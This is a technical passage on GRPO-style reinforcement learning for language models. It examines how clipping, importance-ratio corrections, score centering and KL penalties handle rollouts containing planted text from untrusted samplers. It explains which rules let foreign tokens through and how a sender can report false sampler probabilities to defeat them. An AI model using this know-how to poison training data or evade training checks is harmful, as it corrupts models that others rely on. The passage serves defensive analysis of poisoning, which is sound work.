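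A token's ratio can also keep changing after clipping has removed the token's gradient. Clipping does nothing to bring the ratio back into range, and because all tokens share the same weights, updates meant for other tokens still change it. Wang and colleagues showed that if the gradient of the whole objective points in a direction that changes the ratio the way the token's advantage favors, a small enough step along that gradient will push the ratio further out of range. In over a million samples from standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, this happened between 25% and 45% of the time, depending on the task. On almost all tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the limit was 1.2.

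Planted text easily meets this condition. If a batch contains ten copies of the penguin sentence in ten different solutions, their gradients probably point in similar directions. When one copy passes the limit, the copies still inside it keep raising the sentence's probability everywhere.

Momentum adds to the effect. Many optimizers, including AdamW, step along a running average of recent gradients, so a token's earlier gradients keep changing its probability for a while after the loss clips it.

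Wang and colleagues ran their experiments before GRPO was used on language models, which usually train with very small learning rates, so their ratios of 4 may not be typical today. But the mechanism is the same, and if a planted token's probability did grow by a factor of 4 in every batch, the token would need 7 batches instead of 47.

A proposed remedy called rollback replaces the flat part of the objective with a slope in the opposite direction, which pulls tokens outside the range back toward it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (2020) objects that when a ratio is extremely large, this pull can make the policy swing around the best solution without settling, and that its strength must be tuned for each problem. The standard GRPO objective does not include rollback.

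Even a strict limit on the ratio would apply only to tokens in the batch. Wang and colleagues proved that the sampled token's ratio can stay within the range while the rest of the distribution at that position changes without bound, for example when another token's probability falls to zero. The loss also includes no ratios for prompts outside the batch, so the ratios would not measure the change if a model learned from algebra solutions to mention penguins and then did so in letters and recipes.

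### Large ratios in low-scoring rollouts

The loss doesn't clip tokens in the third row of the table, which have a high ratio and a negative advantage, and their weight ρA grows in proportion to the ratio. In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues saw sudden spikes in the loss and the gradient that could make their models collapse, especially the larger ones. They traced many of these spikes to such tokens.

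Suppose a token's probability is 0.0001 at the start of a batch and the first few updates raise it to 0.01, so its ratio is 100. If the next minibatch contains the same token in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, at a position where its probability has also grown 100-fold, the token's weight is −58. That equals the combined weight of 100 tokens with the same advantage and a ratio of 1. Only tokens with a starting probability of 0.01 or less can reach a ratio of 100, because a probability can't exceed 1.

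Their solution was to put a second limit, δ, on the ratio:

min( min(ρ, δ) A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Jaghouar and colleagues set the new limit δ to 4, with ε = 0.2. When the advantage is positive, the limit changes nothing, because ordinary clipping already caps the ratio at 1.2. When the advantage is negative and the ratio is between 1.2 and 4, the token keeps its full weight of ρA. Above 4, the first term becomes the constant 4A, so the gradient is zero. The limit therefore caps a token's weight at four times its advantage, instead of a hundred times or more. They recommend setting δ above 1 + ε so that training can still move the policy quickly away from bad rollouts. Training became much more stable with the new limit.

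This two-sided clipping protects the run from very large corrections. It does nothing about a planted sentence in a correct answer, and it can delay the sentence's removal. If a planted token's probability has grown more than fourfold within a batch and the token then appears in a wrong answer, the limit removes the gradient that would have lowered that probability. The delay should be short, since the ratio resets to 1 in the next batch.

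They also limited the length of the whole gradient to 0.1, a separate technique called gradient clipping. If a minibatch's gradient exceeds this limit, the trainer shrinks it without changing its direction. This reduces the effect of all tokens by the same factor, so the planted tokens' share of the update stays the same.

Qi and colleagues also found that instability comes from tokens in low-scoring answers, though from ones whose probability had fallen. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually reach 100%. With a ratio-weighted loss and no clipping, training collapsed. They prevented this with a single rule, which dropped a token from a low-scoring answer if the token's probability had fallen by 0.5 or more since the sampler drew it. The rule applied to at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold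 of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse, and neither did measuring the fall from a recomputed probability instead of the sampler's. Their work is a good reason to keep some form of clipping, but it concerns stability when nobody has tampered with the answers. They consider updates on rewarded answers typically safe, which is true only under that condition.

### Raising the upper limit

Clipping slows the growth of planted tokens because they are rare, but it slows the growth of rare, useful tokens too. Many developers would like to weaken clipping for that reason.

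*DAPO* (2025), which describes a GRPO variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. With the usual limit, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in a batch, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. The tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The developers thought this kept the model from trying new approaches, and in their first runs the answers to some prompts had become almost identical. Raising the limit kept the answers more varied. As one of a series of cumulative changes to a 32-billion-parameter model, it also raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 36 to 38. The developers left the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let the trainer push the probability of rare tokens almost to zero.

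The higher limit helps any rare token in a high-scoring answer, whether the token is a good idea or a planted word. At a growth factor of 1.28 per batch, the token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.5 in 35 batches instead of 47.

Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio poorly measures how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, which is inside the clip range, although 19% of the probability has moved. Removing both clip limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 gave the best results and made a 1.7-billion-parameter model learn considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens did not help much, which casts some doubt on *DAPO*'s explanation.

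The paper's own algorithm, DPPO, measures the change in the distribution directly. In its simplest form, it removes a token's gradient if the token's probability has moved more than a fixed amount δ in the direction the advantage favors. (This δ is unrelated to the one in INTELLECT-2.) DPPO was more stable and learned faster than GRPO in all five of the paper's large experiments. For planted text, however, it removes most of the limit on how fast a token's probability can rise. If δ were 0.1 and the sampler had reported a probability of 0.0001, the probability could rise to 0.1 in the first batch and pass 0.5 in the fifth.

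Researchers have good reasons for trying to remove the part of clipping that slows learning from planted text. An operator who relies on it should expect it to weaken as trainers improve.

### Mixing in expert answers on purpose

Some researchers deliberately add outside rollouts, because a model that learns only from its own answers can't learn a method it never tries. Their experiments show what the loss does to text the policy would be unlikely to write.

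In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a method they call LUFFY to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on groups of eight answers, seven of its own and one by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They kept only correct DeepSeek-R1 answers, which all had a reward of 1. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the model's own seven answers were all wrong, the DeepSeek-R1 answer had an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If they were all correct, it had an advantage of 0 and no effect.

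For the expert answers, the ratio's denominator should be DeepSeek-R1's probability for each token. Yan and colleagues set it to 1 instead, which saved computation, avoided problems with mismatched vocabularies, and let them use existing datasets. The ratio is then π, the probability that the policy being trained gives the token.

Yan and colleagues removed clipping in two places. They removed it from the expert answers because, they write, it would be "imbalanced" with a denominator of 1. With that denominator, the ratio equals π and can never exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies. The lower limit applies only to negative advantages, which correct answers never have, so clipping would have had no effect on the expert answers. They also removed it from the model's own seven answers, because the loss was clipping these more often than in ordinary training and they thought this was suppressing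 what the model could learn from the expert.

Unfamiliar tokens in the expert answers had a different problem, which came from the ratio and not from clipping. With a weight of πA, the push on a token's own logit is π(1 − π)A, which is close to zero for rare tokens. The model learned the expert tokens that it already found likely and ignored the rest. To correct this, Yan and colleagues replaced the ratio x with x/(x + 0.1), which changes the push to

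0.1 π(1 − π)A / (π + 0.1)²

The next table compares the push on a token's own logit under three treatments, for an advantage of 1.

| Token's probability | Ratio of 1 (recomputed denominator) | Ratio of π (denominator set to 1) | LUFFY's reshaped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
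| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

LUFFY's reshaping raises the push on the rarest tokens about tenfold, and tokens with probabilities around 0.1 now get the largest push. LUFFY is meant to teach unfamiliar text, but it pushes a token at 0.0001 only about a thousandth as hard as a trainer that simply recomputes the importance ratio's denominator.

The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks show the effect of each change:

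| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Own answers only | 45.5 |
| Own answers only, reshaped ratio | 42.0 |
| Own answers only, no clipping | 44.9 |
| With expert answers | 44.4 |
| With expert answers, reshaped ratio | 47.8 |
| With expert answers, reshaped ratio, no clipping | 50.1 |

Expert answers helped only when the loss stopped suppressing their unfamiliar parts. Removing clipping raised the score by 2.3 points with expert answers and lowered it by 0.6 without them. This fits the view that clipping was limiting learning from outside text in particular, but a 2.3-point difference in one comparison is modest evidence. Yan and colleagues tried five values for the constant and found that 0.1 worked best. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reproduces LUFFY for comparison with another method, also uses 0.1, chosen from three values.

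Yan and colleagues also tested a version closer to recomputation by adding an ordinary imitation loss on the expert answer, which is equivalent to using a ratio of 1 and a constant advantage. The average score was 40.1, lower than training without an expert. The model's answers quickly became longer than the expert's. Training at full weight on every unfamiliar token made the model copy the expert's surface habits without becoming better at mathematics.

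LUFFY also moved the model's style closer to that of DeepSeek-R1, which supplied the outside rollouts. On 1,000 held-out problems, Yan and colleagues compared each model's answers with DeepSeek-R1's using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The model trained on its own answers scored 8.8, and the model trained with LUFFY scored 44.8, even though only one rollout in eight came from outside and the rarest tokens were down-weighted. DeepSeek-R1's style was consistent across tens of thousands of answers, so a phrase that appears in only a few rollouts would probably have less effect.

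### Separating the weight from the clipping

In the PPO objective, the ratio weights each token's gradient and also determines when to clip it. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these two roles separately in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. (REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method.) They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics problems, using rollouts from older versions of the model. The ratio's denominator was the probability given to the token by the version that generated the rollout.

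One variant kept the clipping but dropped the importance weight ρ, so the gradient for a token inside the clipping range was A∇log π instead of ρA∇log π. This variant performed almost identically to GRPO, but removing the clipping as well made training collapse. On stale rollouts, therefore, clipping kept training stable, and the importance weight contributed almost nothing.

With much wider limits, 0.4 and 3 instead of 0.8 and 1.2, the model learned faster and remained stable, except when all the rollouts came from the initial model. Raising the learning rate with the usual limits did not produce the same gain. With an upper limit of 3, a planted token's probability could rise from 0.0001 to 0.5 in 8 batches.

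Another variant dropped every token with a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, regardless of the sign of the advantage. This rule also removes rewarded tokens with tiny ratios, as a filter for unfamiliar tokens would need to. Training improved quickly at first and then tended to collapse, much as Wang and colleagues had found when they left out the minimum. Tokens whose probabilities had moved the wrong way could no longer recover. Training was more stable in a version that restored the gradient for tokens with ratios below 0.4 and a positive advantage, or above 3 and a negative one, but the first condition lets through unfamiliar tokens in correct answers.

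Yao and colleagues also give a small example of what can go wrong without the weight. Three possible answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the sampler produces them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, so the average reward is 0.58. The total push on each answer is its frequency times its reward above the average, which is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 for the second answer and 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the third. The policy ends up giving more probability to the second-best answer than to the best because the sampler produces it more often. Weighting each answer by π/q would cancel the effect of the sampler's frequencies.

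All their experiments used rollouts from earlier versions of the same model, and they leave expert answers for future work. For recent versions, π/q is close to 1 for most tokens, so it is not surprising that removing the weight made little difference. For a hand-written sentence, the ratio might be 0.000002. Dropping the weight because of these results would mean training on that sentence at full strength whenever the answer was correct, since clipping never removes a rewarded token with a low ratio.

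## Correcting with the sampler's own probabilities

Several methods keep the sampler ratio π/q as a weight on each token's gradient, but limit its value. They compute q from the log-probability that the sampler reported when it drew the token. Researchers built these methods to correct training-inference mismatch between a trainer and its own honest samplers, not to keep out planted text. But they can suppress text that clipping the update ratio lets through, because the sampler ratio measures how foreign a token is.

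The methods need limits because a few tokens with high ratios can dominate an update. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. In one trained model, tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of the ratios. A high ratio means that the trainer assigns a token a higher probability than the sampler did. Planted text has very low ratios, which some of these methods leave unchanged.

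### How much honest samplers differ from the trainer

Any threshold on the sampler ratio has to let honest rollouts through, so how tight it can be depends on the size of the mismatch. The average mismatch is small. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small Qwen3 models with a sampler running in 8-bit floating point (FP8). Its log-probabilities differed from the trainer's by about 0.02 per token throughout training, so the ratio was about 2% away from 1. With a 16-bit sampler, the numerical difference was below 0.001.

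Individual tokens can differ much more. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the largest log-probability difference in a batch could reach about 1.0, which corresponds to a probability ratio of 2.7 or 0.37. At one position in a sample answer, the most likely next token was "that" under the sampler but a colon and a line break under the trainer. Such differences can make training fail. With one update per batch and no clipping, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter model fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while a run without mismatch reached 0.753.

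In Miahi's comparison at frozen weights, the ratio was off by more than a factor of 2 for 0.13% of the tokens from the Macs, and for 0.05% when generation and training ran on the same chip. Even shares this small matter if a rule judges whole answers. If the errors were independent, 23% of honest 200-token answers from the Macs would contain at least one such token, as would 93% of 2,000-token answers. That threshold is therefore practical for dropping single tokens, but not whole answers.

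The ratio also exaggerates disagreements about rare tokens. Yu and colleagues write it as

r = p + (1 − p) e^ε

where r is the sampler ratio, p the trainer's probability for the token, and ε the difference between the trainer's and the sampler's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If ε = 1, a token with p = 0.9 has a ratio of 1.17, while a token with p = 0.01 has a ratio of 2.70. In their measurements, the spread of ε hardly depended on how probable the token was. A fixed limit on the ratio therefore acts mostly on rare tokens, even when the two programs disagree no more about them than about common ones.

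### Truncating, masking and clipping the weight

In the formulas below, each weight multiplies A∇log π, the token's ordinary gradient. Some trainers compute r with π in the numerator and others use π_old, but π and π_old are the same at the start of a step.

Truncated importance sampling uses the weight

min(r, C)

with a cap C that is usually 2. The cap stops any token from counting more than double. Low ratios pass through unchanged, so a token with a ratio of 0.0001 keeps a weight of 0.0001.

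Masked importance sampling removes tokens outside a range:

r if α ≤ r ≤ β, and 0 otherwise

IcePop, which the developers of the Ling models introduced in 2025, is the best-known version and uses α = 0.5 and β = 5. In verl, a user selects it by entering `0.5_5.0` in place of the cap C. Unlike PPO's clipping, the mask does not depend on the sign of the advantage, so it removes unfamiliar tokens from high-scoring answers too. Yao and colleagues found that a similar rule with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 tended to make training collapse. IcePop's much wider range is probably one reason it works better.

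CISPO, from the company MiniMax, clips the weight and treats it as a constant:

clip(ratio, low, high)

Every token therefore keeps some gradient, including tokens whose gradient PPO's clipping would remove. Yu and colleagues point out that CISPO's ratio compares the current policy with the old one. It is therefore an update ratio, and starts at 1 if the trainer recomputes the denominator. Other researchers apply the same formula to the sampler ratio, where the lower limit matters a great deal. A lower limit of 0 gives truncated importance sampling, but a lower limit of 0.8 would raise a foreign token's weight from 0.0001 to 0.8.

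Raising low weights can be harmful even when every sampler is honest. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that kept each weight at or above (1 + p)/2, which is about 0.5 for a rare token. With this rule, a small mixture-of-experts model averaged 6.0 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.8 without the lower limit and 28.9 before any reinforcement learning.

The same model scored 31.0 without correction, 31.4 with truncation and 34.2 with IcePop. The paper's own method scored highest, at 34.8, using the weight min(r, 1 + 2.3(1 − p)). The cap rises as p falls, from 1.23 for a token with p = 0.9 to 3.28 for one with p = 0.01, so the method treats disagreements of the same size alike. On two other models, all the corrections scored within two points of one another.

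### One ratio for the whole answer

A trainer can also judge the answer as a whole. The exact correction for a complete answer of T tokens is the product of its ratios:

r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Small errors accumulate in this product. With Li and colleagues' FP8 sampler, the log-probabilities of long answers differed by 8.9 in total, a factor of about 7,300. A preset in Li's guide to verl accepts only answers whose product lies between 0.5 and 2, so it would reject answers with a gap that large even if the policy had generated them.

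GSPO avoids the accumulation by taking the T-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios:

(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)

GSPO then applies PPO's clipping rule to this one number. The usual limits, 0.9997 and 1.0004, are very close together because averaging over many tokens makes the number vary much less than a single token's ratio. The number measures how foreign a rollout is to the policy only if the sampler's probabilities are in the denominator.

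### INTELLECT-3's rule

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, built as the successor to INTELLECT-2. The trainer keeps a token only if its sampler ratio lies between 0.5 and 5, as in IcePop. It also drops the whole rollout if any token's ratio is below 0.00001.

They considered the two-sided mask critical because the mismatch could otherwise crash a run several days in. They chose it over clipped weights to avoid noisy updates from tokens with very high ratios. In an early test of GSPO that allowed rollouts up to eight steps old, the reward and all other metrics collapsed.

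The second part of the rule comes closest to a filter for foreign rollouts. It applies only when the trainer assigns a token a probability 100,000 times lower than the sampler did, which should almost never happen with an honest sampler. The penguin sentence would trigger it, since "Penguins" has a ratio of 0.000002 if the sentence's author truthfully reports a probability of 1.

INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning ran on 60 nodes in the company's own cluster, not on volunteers' machines. The samplers ran on 44 of those nodes and the trainer on the other 16. Nobody had a reason to misreport a probability, so the run tested the rule only against numerical errors and outdated weights.

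### Five foreign tokens in a 200-token answer

Suppose a correct answer has 200 tokens, five of which come from a source other than the policy. The trainer gives each of the five a probability of 0.0001. The sampler drew each with a probability of 0.9 and reports that value. Each of these tokens has a ratio of 0.0001/0.9 = 0.00011, and every other token has a ratio of 1.

| Rule | Weight of the five foreign tokens | Weight of the other 195 |
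|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling, cap 2 | 0.00011 | 1 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 0 | 1 |
| Clipped weight, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Product of ratios, rejected outside 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GSPO with reported probabilities | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Truncation and masking both work well here because the five tokens have almost no direct influence on the update. The answer passes INTELLECT-3's second test, since 0.00011 is above 0.00001, so the other 195 tokens still contribute to the update. Some of them may follow the foreign text and depend on it.

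A mask also applies to each word separately. Once a sentence has begun, some of its words are easy to predict. If the trainer gives one of them a probability of 0.6 and the writer is treated as having typed it with probability 1, its ratio is 0.6 and IcePop keeps it. The model would then learn the predictable parts of the sentence but not the surprising ones.

The product of the ratios is about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰, so a rule that uses it rejects the answer without difficulty. The geometric mean, however, is

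0.00011^(5/200) = 0.80

which gives no hint that the trainer considers five of the tokens almost impossible. GSPO doesn't clip a low ratio when the advantage is positive, so it trains on the whole answer, including the foreign tokens, at 80% of full weight.

verl offers a separate rejection rule that uses the same average. Li's example limits for such rules are 0.7 and 1.3, and this answer would fall within them. Tighter limits would catch it, but averaging over length would hide the same five inserted tokens in a longer answer. In a 2,000-token answer, the geometric mean would be 0.98, which an average error of 0.02 per token also produces.

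A rule based on the worst token doesn't have this weakness. One of verl's options rejects an answer if ½(ln r)² exceeds a set limit for any token. The foreign tokens score 41, however long the answer is. A token the policy generated scores 0.5 if its log-probability is off by 1.0, and the largest importance weight in Miahi's run, 18.5, would score 4.3. That leaves a wide range for the limit, provided that the sampler reports its probabilities correctly.

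### Drift and signal

Truncation and masking improve stability, but neither fully removes the effect of the mismatch. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) explains why by splitting the update into two parts.

Consider one position in an answer, with the preceding text fixed. The trainer gives token v a probability p_v and the sampler draws it with probability q_v. The token's score, s_v, is the gradient of log p_v. Without any correction, the expected update at this position is the average of the reward times the score, over tokens drawn from q. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

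E_q[R s] = E_q[R] × E_q[s] + Cov_q(R, s)

R can be the raw reward or the advantage. The covariance is the signal, because it depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The first term, the drift, depends on the rewards only through their average, so it contains no information about which tokens were better.

When the sampler and trainer agree, the drift is zero. The average score under p is the sum of p_v ∇log p_v, which equals the sum of ∇p_v. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, that sum is the gradient of a constant. Under a different distribution q, the average score is usually not zero. For the logits, averaging the softmax derivatives from the previous section over q gives

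E_q[s] = q − p

The drift therefore raises the probability of tokens that the sampler picks more often than the trainer would, and lowers the probability of the others. In the earlier two-token example, the trainer gives X and Y probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the sampler draws each half the time. If every answer earns a reward of 1, neither token is better, but the expected update still raises Y's logit by 0.4 and lowers X's by 0.4, which moves the trainer toward the sampler.

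Hand-typed text is an extreme case. If q is 1 for the typed token, the score at that position is constant, so its covariance with the reward is zero and the entire update is drift.

### Why a group baseline does not remove the drift

Subtracting the group's mean reward usually doesn't remove the drift, even though the drift is proportional to the average reward. The advantages in a group add up to zero, but the drift arises separately at each position, where the expected advantage usually isn't zero.

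In the earlier group of 12 answers, a correct answer had an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Suppose that 80% of the answers continuing from a good first step are correct. The expected advantage there is 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 0.58 = 1.27, so the trainer imitates the sampler with that strength. After a serious mistake from which only 5% of answers recover, the expected advantage is −0.46, and the trainer moves away from the sampler. This applies to every token at that position, including those that make no difference to the result. For example, late in a correct solution, where nearly all continuations are correct, the trainer imitates even a harmless-looking sentence with a strength of almost 1.73.

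Marek and Ryabinin argue that training starts to collapse when the sampler is a slightly distorted copy of the trainer. The trainer moves toward the copy, the system makes a new distorted copy of the result, and the error grows with each round. Imitation alone doesn't cause collapse, since developers routinely train models on text from other models or people without correcting for the source.

They tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that learned Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on a fixed set of answers was stable only if no reward was negative. When the sampler instead kept copying the trainer's weights, with a small fixed error added, non-negative rewards gave the least stable training and group-centered rewards the most stable. This fits the argument that centering shrinks the drift without eliminating it.

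Monitoring stability is also a poor way to detect planted text. A person who keeps submitting the same sentence is a fixed source, so the model can learn the sentence without any sign of collapse.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, score centering, subtracts the average score under the sampler from the score of each token:

s_v − E_q[s]

The corrected score averages to zero under q, so the drift disappears and only the covariance remains. For the logits, the correction means using the sampler's probabilities in place of the trainer's, so the push on the drawn token's logit changes from (1 − p)A to (1 − q)A.

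With score centering, a foreign token written with certainty has q = 1, so its push is zero. The five tokens in the 200-token answer have q = 0.9, so each gets a push of 0.1A. That push would be 0.9999A without correction and about 0.00011A with truncated importance sampling. Score centering by itself is a much weaker filter than the ratio for text that the sampler wrote with high but not complete certainty.

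It also needs more information from the sampler. The average runs over the whole vocabulary, which has 152,000 tokens in Qwen3. Storing all those log-probabilities for 1,024 long rollouts would take 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin have the sampler send only its 128 highest log-probabilities at each position. The trainer fills in the rest from its own distribution, rescaled to match the sampler's remaining probability. Runs with this approximation took at most 1% longer.

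They compared score centering with other corrections under three kinds of mismatch. In the first, they added random noise to the weights of a 0.6-billion-parameter sampler. Truncated importance sampling was stable at the lowest noise level but collapsed after about 180 steps at the middle level and 40 at the highest. Only score centering, alone or combined with truncation or masking, avoided collapse at the highest level.

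In the second, they reduced the sampler's numerical precision. A 30-billion-parameter model trained well with an FP8 sampler even without correction, reaching 58% accuracy on its training problems. When they also cut the sampler's stored results for earlier tokens to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps. Masked importance sampling failed later, while score centering reached 52% and truncation 51%. With an even cruder sampler, score centering reached 30% and truncation 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

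The third kind was staleness, where the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps. Score centering then worked best combined with truncation or masking, because the covariance still uses the sampler's distribution, which differs too much from the trainer's after many updates.

Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe so that differences would show up in short runs, and many of the runs with the larger model used a single random seed. The comparison provides little evidence about which correction is best under mild mismatch, where most of them performed about equally.

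### Refinements from October and November 2026

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show when a trainer needs score centering in addition to a group baseline. If the trainer gives each answer a single weight, the average weighted score is the same constant for every answer to a prompt. Advantages that sum to zero cancel this constant, so the baseline is enough. With one weight per token, the average scores depend on the text so far and add up to different totals in different answers, so the baseline can't cancel them. Exact ratios would make each average zero, but truncated, masked or clipped ratios don't. A trainer that limits its token weights therefore needs score centering, with or without a group baseline.

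To separate numerical error from the effect of outdated weights, Li and colleagues computed a third probability for each token, using the sampler's weights in the trainer's software. The numerical error stayed about the same size throughout training, but the mismatch from outdated weights grew, because each biased update moved the trainer further from the sampler and made the next update more biased. In 40-step runs on Countdown with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, score centering with an FP8 sampler reached 46.5% accuracy, the same as training without mismatch. With a sampler that never received new weights, score centering reached 12.2% alone and 32.0% when combined with truncated importance weights. PPO with a recomputed denominator ended at 0%.

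Their own method uses score centering for the numerical error and a clipped ratio for the lag. It also sends new model weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below half the batch. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the average squared lag ratio, and it drops when a few tokens have most of the importance weight. The method scored 31.7% with the outdated 0.6-billion-parameter sampler, no better than centering with truncation. It had an advantage with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where updating the sampler prevented collapses.

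*Regularized Score Centering*, by Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), adds a KL penalty that keeps the trainer's next-token distribution close to the sampler's. They found that plain score centering failed with very outdated samplers and on tasks where early actions change what the model can do later. They also disagree with Marek and Ryabinin about the 128 probabilities, having found that estimating the average score from random draws gave better results in every comparison.

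With truncated weights, their method matched or beat every alternative on six interactive tasks, though the size of the gain varied. On the navigation task BabyAI, it scored 9.9 times the best competing method's 1.8%. On a shopping task, it tied with decoupled PPO at 74.8%.

Their penalty pulls the trainer toward the sampler. That makes sense when the sampler is an outdated copy of the trainer, but when the sampler is untrusted, it adds another pull toward the sender's text. The pull on a token is proportional to r ln(1/r), so it is tiny for the five foreign tokens and strongest for tokens with ratios around 0.37.

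### Rollouts from consumer Macs

Miahi's run for Pluralis, a company that develops decentralized training, was a practical test under large honest mismatch. In July 2026, the 14 Macs generated rollouts for an 8.3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that learned to answer biomedical questions by searching 16 million paper abstracts. The Macs and the trainer differed in hardware and precision, and a typical group of rollouts was about two weight versions (eight optimizer steps) old when the trainer used it.

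The trainer used DPPO's rule with the probabilities that the Macs had logged. It dropped a token if

A > 0 and π − q > 0.2, or A < 0 and q − π > 0.2

and weighted the remaining tokens by the ratio, with a cap of 20 for extreme values. Miahi preferred the difference because the ratio exaggerates disagreements about rare tokens. At frozen weights, only 0.08% of the Macs' tokens had a difference above 0.2, compared with the 6.5% whose ratios fell outside the usual clip range.

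Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 29% to 63% over 444 optimizer steps, and the rule dropped about 0.3% of tokens. The trainer also applied a small KL penalty, rejected rollouts more than three versions old, and used each group at most three times. The run shows that these measures together can handle a large mismatch, but it does not show which of them were necessary.

The rule would not drop the five foreign tokens. Their probabilities under π and q differ by 0.9, far more than the threshold, but π is lower than q and the advantage is positive. DPPO keeps such tokens because the update would bring the two policies closer together. This corrects a genuine mismatch between the policies, but with planted text it would train the model to write like the sender. Only the ratio weight of 0.00011 prevents this.

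### When the sampler reports a false probability

All of these corrections trust the probability that the sampler reports, so a sender can set the weight of their own tokens.

Samplers sometimes report the wrong probabilities by accident. Many generation programs use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the remaining tokens had a combined probability of 0.9, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.45 is drawn half the time. A program that reports 0.45 therefore gives the wrong denominator for the importance ratio. Li and colleagues advise having the sampler report probabilities from the rescaled distribution it drew from. They also advise sending token IDs instead of text, because converting text back into tokens can split it differently.

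A sender can defeat the correction by deliberately reporting false probabilities. When the weights are public, the sender can report the trainer's own values. In the penguin example, reporting 0.0001 for each of the five foreign tokens, instead of 0.9, gives a ratio of 1. Truncation, masking, INTELLECT-3's rule and every whole-answer ratio then handle the answer as they would one the current policy had written. Reporting a probability below the trainer's value gives the token extra weight, up to 2 with the usual truncation and 5 with IcePop.

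Score centering has the same weakness. If the sender copies the trainer's 128 highest probabilities, the calculated average score is zero and the trainer subtracts nothing. Small numerical differences wouldn't expose the copy either, because honest samplers have them too.

Li's guide recommends rejecting whole answers when extreme ratios are likely to come from garbage or adversarial samples. That works for garbage from a malfunctioning machine, but an adversary who knows the rule can avoid extreme ratios. An operator who doesn't control the samplers therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reported probability, such as a check of the random draw.

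The false report leaves a trace in the trainer's own log-probabilities. A sender who reports a probability of 0.0001 for each of five tokens claims to have drawn a sequence that would occur about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The ratio doesn't show this because the same small number appears in its numerator and denominator.

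## What the KL penalty adds

A sender of rollouts can't weaken GRPO's KL penalty by misreporting probabilities, because the penalty compares the current policy with the reference policy and the trainer runs both. This comparison also can't distinguish planted text from text the policy wrote. The penalty therefore limits what the policy learns from planted text only by limiting how far it moves from the reference policy in general.

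### The pull on one token

For each submitted token, GRPO computes

k = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

and adds βk to the loss. Differentiating with respect to log π gives −π_ref/π from the first term and +1 from the second, so the penalty pulls the token's log-probability down with a strength of

β(1 − π_ref/π)

At the start of a run, π equals π_ref for every token, so the penalty's pull is zero, even for "Penguins" with its probability of 0.000002. The pull grows to 0.5β once training has doubled the token's probability and to 0.9β after a tenfold rise, but it never reaches β.

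The advantage and the KL penalty both multiply the gradient of log π, so the penalty's coefficient can be subtracted directly from the advantage. With an advantage of 1.73 and β = 0.1, the net push on a planted token never falls below 1.63. β would have to exceed 1.73 to cancel the push. With β = 2, the penalty would balance the advantage once the token's probability had risen 7.4-fold, which would hold "Penguins" at about 0.000015. But the same advantage could then raise a useful token that starts at 0.01 only to 0.074.

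Easier problems give smaller positive advantages. In a group of 12 with rewards of 0 and 1, the smallest is 0.30, which occurs when 11 answers are correct. This is still three times the KL penalty's largest pull at β = 0.1.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves and penalizes deviations equally in every direction. In its tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration.

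### After the model has learned the text

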